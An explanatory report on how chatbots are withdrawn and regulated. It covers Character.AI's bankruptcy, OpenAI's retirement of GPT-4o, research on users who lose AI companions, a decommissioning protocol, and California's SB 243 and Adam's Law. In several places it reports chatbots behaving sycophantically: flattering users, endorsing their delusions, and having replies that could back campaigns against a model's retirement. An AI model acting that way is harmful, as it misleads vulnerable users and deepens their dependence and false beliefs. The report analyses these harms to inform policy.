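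### Bankruptcy and the fate of the chats

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, less than a year after the closure. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". The accounts point to a cause other than protecting teenagers, though a competitor might conclude that such protection is ruinous.

Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) relays figures that 404 Media found in the chief executive's court declaration. From January to August 2026 the company spent $56.1 million on computing, about $7 million a month, but its total revenue had never exceeded $5.3 million a month. If teenagers had brought in 10% of that peak revenue, matching their share of users, losing them would have cost about $0.5 million a month. By August the company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month.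 Legal costs contributed to the bankruptcy, but they arose from how the product had worked before the closure.

The bankruptcy meant that everyone else could suddenly lose the platform, because the company said it would wind it down if no suitable buyer appeared. In early December the company chose a buyer, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, which bid over $32 million. As of 5 December the sale still needed court approval, and hearings were due on 7 and 8 December.

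A coalition of 42 state attorneys general opposes a bankrupt chatbot startup's plan to sell its users' data, according to *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Dupré, 2026). The coalition says the data include the chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the company had promised users not to sell their data.

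In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), Character.AI says that user information will move with the platform so that people can keep their characters and chat histories. It will not transfer the accounts of users under 18, and it denies that it is selling data to a data buyer.

Both sides are defending something users need. An adult who has talked to the same character for two years can keep it only if a new owner receives the intimate record of those conversations. Smirks and Pangs also has no track record, because it was formed the day before Character.AI picked it as the opening bidder. It will not receive teenagers' chats, but teenagers apparently stand to lose whatever they still had on the platform. Users can export their data, but a transcript doesn't let them keep talking to the character.

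### GPT-4o's removal, return and retirement

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it released GPT-5, but restored the model for paying subscribers after users objected strongly (The Decoder, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*, 2026). On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and it removed the model as planned.

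OpenAI (2026) said in the January notice that it had brought GPT-4o back because some subscribers needed more time to move their work to another model and preferred its "conversational style and warmth". It said it was now retiring the model because GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 had better personalities and more settings for warmth, and because only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Retiring it would also let the company concentrate on the models most people used.

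OpenAI gave no safety reason for the withdrawal, although most of the delusional conversations that Moore and colleagues studied were with GPT-4o. Safety may have influenced the decision, but the reasons OpenAI gave amount to simplifying its product line.

The 0.1% figure makes the affected group look smaller than it was. Among 500 million users, 0.1% is 500,000 people. Free users could not choose GPT-4o, so including them lowers the percentage. If 5% of users paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of subscribers. People who talked to GPT-4o once or twice a week would also be missing from most days' counts.

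Low usage is also a poor sign that a model is safe to remove. Suppose a model has 10,000 users, of whom 100 are deeply attached to it. When a better model appears, 90% of the ordinary users leave but only 10% of the attached ones do. The old model now has 990 ordinary users and 90 attached ones, so the attached share has risen from 1% to about 8%. A developer that waits for usage to fall before removing the model will hurt fewer people, but most of the attached users, who have the most to lose, will still be using it.

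Individuals had 15 days' notice. Business and education customers had 64 days, because they could keep using GPT-4o in Custom GPTs (versions of ChatGPT set up for a particular purpose) until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. A company that has to rebuild a workflow needs time, but someone who has lost a confidant may also need time to adjust.

Users who moved to GPT-5.1 soon had to move again, because OpenAI retired that model on 11 March, 26 days after it retired GPT-4o. If someone reopened an old GPT-4o conversation, a newer model would continue it.

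| Withdrawal | Warning | Main stated reason | What users could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Claude conversation, since August 2025 | Several attempts to redirect the user | Possible harm to Claude | Start a new chat or branch off the old one |
| Character.AI's open-ended chat for under-18s, November 2025 | 27 days, with a falling daily limit | Possible effects of open-ended chat on teenagers | Make stories and videos with characters |
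| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, February 2026 | 15 days for most users | Few users and better successors | Use newer models |

### What happens to people who lose a companion

Three studies have examined users after a chatbot changed or disappeared. In February 2023, the company behind Replika removed erotic role-play from its companion chatbot. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and several colleagues studied users' reactions and then ran related experiments. Users who felt that their Replika had become someone else were more likely to mourn it and to think less of the new version. The researchers also found that users felt closer to their companion than to their best human friend.

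Soulmate, another companion app, shut down in September 2023. Jaime Banks of Syracuse University surveyed 58 of its users around that time. Some were indifferent, while others grieved as they would for a person. Some tried to recreate their companion in another app.

Huiqian Lai used 1,482 social media posts to study the campaign to save GPT-4o after August 2025. Some posters had built the model into their work, and others had become attached to it as a companion. Lai concludes that people organised largely because OpenAI had taken away their choice, and that how a company makes such a change can matter as much as the change itself.

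These three studies show that the distress is real for some people, but not how common it is or how long it lasts. Grieving users have more reason than indifferent ones to answer a survey or post about a campaign. None of the studies compared people who lost a companion with similar people who kept theirs, so they can't show whether the loss left people better or worse off a year later.

Zhao and colleagues' trial did have a comparison group, and two weeks without AI made people slightly less lonely. But its participants had volunteered, mostly used AI for work, and knew they would get it back. Their situation was very different from that of someone who learns that a companion will be permanently withdrawn in 15 days.

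OpenAI could have learned much more from the GPT-4o retirement by staggering it. It could have removed the model for a random half of the remaining users on 13 February and for the rest on 13 April, and surveyed both halves at the end of March. The difference between their answers would have shown the effect of about six weeks without GPT-4o. Everyone was going to lose the model anyway, so this would have been much easier to justify than taking a companion away from people just for research.

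### How fast to withdraw

Users' dependence on a chatbot is a reason to withdraw it, but it also makes withdrawal harmful. If a user has stopped seeing friends because GPT-4o was easier company, each further month of use may isolate them more, but removing GPT-4o leaves them with nobody.

Retiring a model or feature gradually gives people time to move their work, save what they want to keep, say goodbye, and perhaps renew contact with other people. A falling daily limit, like Character.AI's, also has the advantage of affecting the heaviest users first, since someone who chats for 20 minutes a day won't notice a two-hour cap.

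But a slow retirement prolongs whatever harm the model is doing. It also gives users time to campaign for a reversal, and if the model is sycophantic, its replies may well support their objections. If new users can still choose the model during the notice period, some will become attached too. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for six months, apparently without restricting it to people who had used it before.

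A simple calculation shows what the choice depends on. Let h be the harm from each further week of use. Suppose that losing the model without warning would do 10 units of harm, and that each week of notice removes a fifth of what remains. With n weeks of notice, the total harm is

hn + 10 × 0.8ⁿ

If h is 0.1, the best notice period is 14 weeks. If h is 1, it is four weeks. If h is 3, the developer should withdraw the model immediately, because even the first week of notice does more harm than it prevents. The numbers are invented, but the calculation shows that a developer needs some estimate of the harm from continued use to choose a sensible notice period.

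Suddenly losing a model also does more harm the longer people have used it. OpenAI rolled back the April 2025 update within days, so hardly anyone can have become attached to that version. The version it restored stayed the default until August, and by then many users had become attached to it. This is the strongest argument for detecting problems quickly. A developer that notices a problem in the first week can act abruptly without doing much harm, but after a year all its options are bad.

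When people already depend on a model, a reasonable compromise would be to close it to new users immediately, cap existing users' daily use, and lower the cap over some weeks. Users at risk of suicide would need a different approach, such as being moved immediately to a safer model and offered human help. Nobody has shown that this gradual sequence works better than withdrawing the model all at once. Character.AI used a version of it with teenagers, but there seems to be no published study of how they fared.

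### Plans written before the shutdown

A developer under pressure from protesters, lawyers or creditors is badly placed to work all this out. It can set out in advance, in written procedures, what would trigger a withdrawal, who can order it, and who will help the people affected and deal with any remaining problems.

The Australian government has such rules for its own agencies. Under *Statement 41* of its AI standard, an agency that shuts down a system must keep its compliance records, disable the computers dedicated to it, and wipe or securely repurpose the hardware. *Decommission*, the overview of that part of the standard, refers to other guidance on understanding the consequences and involving the people affected. The firm requirements concern machines and records. They suit a system that sorts tax returns, but an agency could meet all of them and still shut down a companion chatbot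 without warning.

In *AI Debris*, Frimpong (2026) argues that institutions wrongly treat withdrawal as a technical ending. "AI debris" is what a system leaves behind: distrust, responsibility that nobody accepts, lost skills, contaminated records, routines built around the system, and unrepaired harm to particular people.

Frimpong's best evidence is a Dutch scandal over childcare benefits. From 2013 to 2019 the tax authority used an algorithm to flag possible fraud, and a parliamentary inquiry found that the authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families. The harm continued after the authority stopped using the algorithm. Many families were in debt, and government reports in 2021 indicated that fewer than half of the recognised victims had received compensation.

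Frimpong proposes a 13-step protocol that starts with a trigger defined in advance and a signed authorisation. The organisation then preserves the system's outputs and decision logs, reviews incidents and near misses, and checks for each kind of debris. It continues to accept complaints and compensation claims, names an officer responsible for the remaining risk, and records what it has learned.

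Frimpong wrote the protocol for organisations that use AI to make decisions about people, so it needs some adapting. "Lost skills", for example, means that staff can no longer do a task without the system. For a companion chatbot, the equivalent would be that users have fallen out of the habit of confiding in friends.

Frimpong reports no trial of the protocol. The Dutch case illustrates the problem the protocol is meant to solve, but the tax authority never used it. Companies have good reason not to try it, because a plaintiff's lawyer would ask for any candid incident review. Frimpong therefore expects the protocol to work only if regulators or large customers require it and the law gives some protection to organisations that report their failures honestly.

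### The protocol applied to GPT-4o

The table compares the main parts of Frimpong's protocol with what OpenAI has made public. The company may have done more internally.

| Part of the protocol | What OpenAI did | What it could have added |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger set in advance | Gave its reasons when it announced the date | Conditions for retirement, published when it restored GPT-4o in August |
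| Preserved records | Kept users' chats available and the model in its programming interface | A set of conversations from consenting users, for research on harm |
| Incident review | Published an account of the April 2025 update | A similar account of the version that stayed the default until August |
| Check on people still affected | Acknowledged that some would feel frustrated | Surveys of remaining users before and after the retirement |
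| Complaints and redress | Gave no dedicated route in the notice | Trained staff for users who report harm or distress |
| Named officer | Signed the notice "OpenAI" | One person answerable for the remaining users |
| Lessons kept | Used feedback on warmth to shape GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 | Launch tests for attachment to a model, with a retirement plan for each one |

The missing trigger probably mattered most. In August, having just seen how users react to a sudden removal, OpenAI could have announced that it would close GPT-4o to new users immediately and retire it in February unless surveys showed that the remaining users needed longer. People would have had six months' notice instead of 15 days, and OpenAI would have had a reason to conduct the surveys.

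Character.AI did better than OpenAI on one small point. Its October notice linked to sources of support and explained how users could export or delete their data, while OpenAI's January notice did neither.

Frimpong's protocol has no step for handing a conversation over to another model, and a chatbot developer would need one. When newer models took over GPT-4o's old chats, they had to continue from whatever it had written, including any delusions it had endorsed. DelusionEval tests almost exactly this situation, so OpenAI could run the same test on a retiring model's longest conversations and start a fresh chat wherever the successor did badly.

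Even a safe successor may upset people if it appears under the same name in the same conversation. Replika users grieved most when they felt that someone else had taken their companion's place. Clearly telling users that a different model is now replying might hurt them less than letting them discover it from a change in tone.

Some users will avoid the handover. OpenAI kept GPT-4o in its API, so a determined user or a small company can rebuild the companion outside ChatGPT. People who use the rebuilt companion keep the familiar voice but lose ChatGPT's break reminders, routing to safer models and alerts to a trusted contact.

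## Laws that require monitoring of companion chatbots

OpenAI, Anthropic and Character.AI mostly chose for themselves what to monitor and when to act, and could reverse those choices. A few governments have begun to make some monitoring compulsory. California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, was one of the first laws on companion chatbots. It came after a New York law but was the first with protections tailored to minors, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*.

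### What SB 243 requires

SB 243, which LegiScan's *Companion chatbots* (2025) reproduces in full, has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers any AI system that responds in a human-like way, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many interactions. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical assistance, video game characters that can't discuss topics such as mental health, and simple voice assistants.

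The definition depends on what a chatbot can do, not on how the company markets it. In *Adam's Law*, Eichen and Leong (2026) therefore expect it to cover some general-purpose chatbots as well as companion apps.

An operator, meaning whoever offers the chatbot to people in California, has these duties:

- It must tell users that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person could be misled.
- It must maintain and publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide or self-harm, which includes referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. Without a protocol, it may not let the chatbot talk to anyone.
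- If it knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose that the chatbot is AI, remind the user to take a break at least every three hours, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material.
- It must warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors.
- From 1 July 2027, it must report every year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention.

Anyone injured by a violation can sue for an injunction, legal fees, and the greater of their actual damages or $1,000 per violation. The law has no civil penalties, as the Daily Journal points out, so enforcement depends largely on lawsuits by injured users.

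The statute doesn't specify how to count violations. Suppose a company never shows break reminders to a 15-year-old who chats for 12 hours a day for three weeks. The minimum award is $84,000 if each missing reminder is a violation (four a day for 21 days, at $1,000 each), but only $1,000 if the whole failure is one violation. The teenager would also have to show that the missing reminders caused an injury, which is difficult because there is little evidence that reminders help.

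SB 243 would do almost nothing to protect an adult in Allan Brooks's position. Its break reminders are only for users known to be minors, and its crisis protocol covers suicide and self-harm, not delusions about mathematics.

### What the annual reports will reveal

Each report will give the number of crisis referrals the operator issued in the previous calendar year and describe the operator's protocols for responding to suicidal thoughts. Reports may not contain personal information, and the Office of Suicide Prevention will publish the data. Operators do not have to file until July 2027, so the law has not yet produced official figures.

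Those figures will be hard to interpret. Take two hypothetical companies with the same number of users:

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with suicidal thoughts | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Share the company detects | 40% | 90% |
| Correct referrals | 4,000 | 4,500 |
| Referrals in error | 500 | 1,500 |
| Referrals it reports | 4,500 | 6,000 |
| Conversations it misses | 6,000 | 500 |

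Company B reports a third more referrals than Company A, although it has half as many crises and misses far fewer of them. Operators don't have to report their detectors' error rates or even their number of users, so readers couldn't tell from the reports which company was safer.

A 2025 draft of the law would have produced better data. According to a California Assembly analysis, it would have required operators to report how often suicidal thoughts came up, including when the chatbot prompted them, and to submit to regular third-party audits. The final law has neither requirement. It still requires operators to measure suicidal thoughts by "evidence-based methods", but it doesn't specify which methods qualify or make operators report the measurements.

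Dependence and delusion won't appear in the reports. OpenAI estimates that heightened emotional attachment is as common among its users as suicidal planning, but only suicidal planning would add to the referral count.

### Compliance and lawsuits so far

A company can have a crisis protocol that often fails, as the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests of ChatGPT's teen accounts showed. The statute requires the protocol to provide for referrals but doesn't set a minimum success rate, so a court would have to decide how many missed cases amount to a violation.

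The main lawsuits have not yet resolved such questions. Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026, and Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) describes the case as the first chatbot harm suit brought by a state. But Kentucky's attorney general does not enforce California's SB 243. In August 2026 the law firm Gibbs Mura (2026) sued the same company in a federal court in California, alleging that its chatbots can cause or contribute to addiction, depression and self-harm. Much of the conduct at issue in cases against Character.AI also predates SB 243.

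Character.AI's bankruptcy also shows a weakness of relying on private lawsuits. A bankruptcy filing generally pauses lawsuits against the company, and a plaintiff who eventually wins may have to share its remaining assets with other creditors.

### Adam's Law

On 10 September 2026 California's governor signed a second statute, SB 1119, known as Adam's Law. It replaces SB 243's special duties towards minors with much more demanding ones (text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119*, 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of the replacement duties start on 1 July.

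SB 1119, read by itself, therefore leaves six months in which neither the old break reminders nor the new limits apply. SB 300, another bill to amend the same section, could affect this gap if enacted. It was before an Assembly committee in July 2026, according to LegiScan's *Companion chatbots* (2026).

Under SB 243, a company has duties towards minors only if it knows they are minors, which gives it a reason not to find out. Adam's Law requires operators to determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. Phones and app stores will supply an age bracket for many users. Eichen and Leong report that, for chatbots on the web, the proposed regulations allow methods such as facial analysis and identity documents but not a user's own statement of age.

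Several of the protections address slow harm directly. By default, a child may chat for at most one hour per session and two hours per day, and the chatbot may not remember earlier conversations or send push notifications. Only a parent can change these settings. Like a break reminder, a time limit works without a classifier, so it can protect a teenager whose messages all look harmless.

Operators must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from claiming to be sentient, simulating romantic interest, discouraging breaks, giving "excessive praise or flattery", or encouraging children to rely on it for emotional support. Some of these behaviors overlap with the risk factors in Microsoft's detector, but the detector does not cover flattery. To show compliance, an operator would need a way to measure flattery, including how much praise is disproportionate to the context.

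Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, an operator that allows children to use it must assess the risk of several harms, describe its evaluations, and reasonably mitigate any risk it finds. Psychological harm counts only if it would be severe and reasonably foreseeable for "a reasonable child". This wording could exclude much of what SIM-VAIL tests, because a reply that is safe for most children may still worsen a particular child's OCD or psychosis.

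It's also uncertain which updates would require an assessment. A substantial modification is one that "materially changes" the chatbot's functionality or performance. OpenAI described its April 2025 update to GPT-4o as "subtle changes", and a company that saw its update that way might have skipped the assessment.

Operators must complete a first independent audit by 1 January 2029, or before a chatbot's public release if that is later, and repeat it every two years. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. Character.AI's revenue peaked at the equivalent of about $64 million a year, so a company of its size would be exempt until then, even though cases like those against Character.AI are part of the reason for such laws.

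The public will see only a high-level summary of each audit. The state attorney general will receive a longer summary and can request the full report for cause, but must keep it confidential. Earlier drafts, which CalMatters (2026) reproduces, would have sent every audit report to the attorney general and required an annual public report on them.

An operator can avoid most of these duties by excluding children, as Character.AI did with open-ended chat. It then has to check ages and publish how it does so, but it doesn't have to assess the chatbot's psychological risks. The law may therefore keep some children away from harmful products without producing any evidence about the adults who still use them.

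### China's draft measures and the EU AI Act

In December 2025, China's internet regulator proposed draft measures on human-like AI interaction services that would require providers to assess users' emotions and degree of dependence. California's laws don't require companies to look for dependence in each user. The Chinese draft would also require providers to intervene when they found extreme emotions or addiction, and to remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use. If a user explicitly threatened suicide or self-harm, a person would have to take over the conversation and try to reach a guardian or emergency contact. Any final version may differ from the draft.

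These duties would cover adults, so they fit interaction harms better than SB 243 does. They would also require companies to judge every user's mental state, and many of the users they flagged would probably be false alarms, as with other detectors of rare conditions.

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires providers of "high-risk" systems to collect and analyse data on how the systems perform in use, which the Act calls post-market monitoring. They must also report serious incidents, such as deaths and serious harm to health, to national authorities. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) gives August 2026 as the start date for high-risk duties, which was the original timetable. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing many of these duties, to December 2027 at the latest for most of the uses the Act lists.

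The date matters little for most chatbots, because neither general chatbots nor companion chatbots are normally high-risk. The listed uses include hiring, education and credit scoring, but not friendship. Separately, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must track and report serious incidents. A suicide linked to a chatbot built on such a model could count as one, but a user who gradually stopped seeing friends probably would not.

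| | Harm it makes visible | Who sees the data | How it could stop a chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 243 | Suicidal thoughts, through a count of referrals | The public | A court order in a lawsuit by an injured user |
| Adam's Law, mostly from July 2027 | Harms to children that operators assess | The company and its auditor, with summaries for the state and public | A court order sought by the attorney general or a harmed child |
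| China's draft | Extreme emotions and dependence in any user | The provider, with safety assessments for regulators | An order from regulators |
| EU AI Act | Serious incidents, for the systems and models it covers | Authorities | An order from authorities |

None of these rules sets a level of harm at which a company must suspend its chatbot. If an auditor in California found that a company's protections for children didn't work, the chatbot could stay online until the company acted or a court intervened.

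### Why compliance is hard to judge

A regulator needs an agreed measurement and a normal value to compare it with. Neither exists yet for chatbots in public use, according to participants in the 2025 workshops on which Rao and colleagues base much of their NIST report. The participants described a lack of monitoring standards and asked how to set baselines and thresholds that would trigger a review. One asked how anyone could trust companies' internal compliance monitoring when there were so many compliance failures.

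The report collects views from about 200 outside experts, federal specialists and the literature, and doesn't measure how often companies comply. But the concerns it describes fit California's laws well. "Reasonable measures" against flattery could mean that 1% of replies are flattering, or 10%, and a company could choose the test on which its model does best. Even an honest auditor might only be able to confirm that the company followed its own policy.

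Rao and colleagues note related problems with incident reports: databases use different criteria, companies have few incentives to report, and some harms are spread across thousands of people and may be unobservable in any one of them. For example, a parent may report a frightening conversation, but a teenager may grow lonelier without any single event to report.

### Copying drug-safety surveillance

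Drug trials are often too small or too short to reveal rare or delayed effects, so regulators have long collected reports of harm after a drug goes on sale. Williams and Scurrell propose a similar system for AI, run by evaluators who are financially independent of the developers.

Under the plan, simulated users, including children and older adults, would continuously test systems in use. Experts such as child psychologists and specialists in cognitive ageing would investigate the problems those tests found. Evaluators would also monitor real use and compare each age group with its own baseline, so that the average for all users would not hide a sharp rise in teenagers' use, for example.

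Williams and Scurrell divide life into six stages and consider five characteristics that affect risk, such as how well people understand what the system is and how easily they can stop using it. Four of the five are elevated after 65, more than at any other stage. California's new protections end at 18, so they would not cover a lonely 80-year-old who controls their own savings and trusts a companion chatbot too much. But the five characteristics are hypotheses that nobody has validated as predictors of harm from AI.

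Drug regulators also compare products with one another. One common measure divides the share of a drug's reports that mention a particular effect by the same share for all other drugs. If 40 of 1,000 reports about one chatbot described lost friendships, compared with 100 of 10,000 reports about its competitors, the ratio would be

(40 / 1,000) / (100 / 10,000) = 4

That would justify an investigation but would not prove that the chatbot caused the losses, since news coverage or a lonelier user base could produce the same ratio. Calculating the ratio would require every company's users to report to one place in the same categories. Adam's Law requires operators to accept reports about risks to children from third parties, and the attorney general must set up a public complaint system by 2028. That system could supply the data for the ratio if it recorded complaints consistently.

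The analogy with drugs is weaker in other ways. A drug stays the same for years, while a chatbot may change several times between two audits. Doctors who don't work for the manufacturer can notice a drug's side effects, but the company that runs a chatbot usually has the only record of what it told the user. Regulators can also withdraw a drug's licence, but general chatbots usually don't have one.

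### Cost, privacy and delay

While Adam's Law was before the legislature, a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce called its obligations overly prescriptive and burdensome, and the American Innovators Network said they would impose disproportionate costs on startups, according to a California Assembly analysis. An audit does cost a small company a much larger share of its revenue than it costs a large one. But a small companion app can do as much harm to each user as a large one, so exempting companies from audits based on revenue would save them money without taking risk into account.

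Li and colleagues suggest instead that the amount of evidence required should depend on the product's role. A tool for one isolated task would need much less testing than a chatbot marketed as a permanent confidant. This seems a better rule than a revenue threshold, although companies would have an incentive to understate their products' roles. Defining chatbots by what they can do, as SB 243 does, would make that harder.

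Privacy is the more difficult objection, because a baseline by age requires the evaluator to know users' ages and follow their use over time. Li and colleagues warn against using safety to justify unlimited surveillance, and recommend collecting little data, keeping it briefly and asking for consent. Adam's Law makes a similar compromise by turning off chatbots' memory for children by default but letting operators use information from earlier conversations when they need it to keep a child safe. An operator may therefore look for growing dependence across conversations, but the law does not specifically require it to.

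Delaying an update can reduce safety as well as convenience. Suppose an update would cut bad replies to teenagers in crisis from 2,000 a week to 1,000. Delaying it for a ten-week audit would lead to 10,000 extra bad replies. After the first audit, Adam's Law requires an early audit only when the operator's own assessment shows that a modification increases the risk to children. This lets companies release improvements quickly, but it also gives them an incentive to find no increase in risk. Li and colleagues propose introducing safeguards that a company can easily reverse, with researchers gathering stronger evidence in the meantime.

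### Whether a legal duty reduces harm

No study yet shows that SB 243 or any of these other rules has reduced harm. A fall in lawsuits or a rise in crisis referrals wouldn't show this, since both could have other causes.

Researchers could use the time limits in Adam's Law to find out. The limits apply by default at 17 and end at 18, at least for companies that check ages, so researchers could compare users' loneliness and dependence shortly before and after their 18th birthdays. Users go through many other changes at that age, such as leaving school, so researchers would need to make the same comparison in a state without the limits. They would also need companies to share usage records. Adam's Law doesn't require that, and its restrictions on sharing children's personal information could give companies a reason to refuse.
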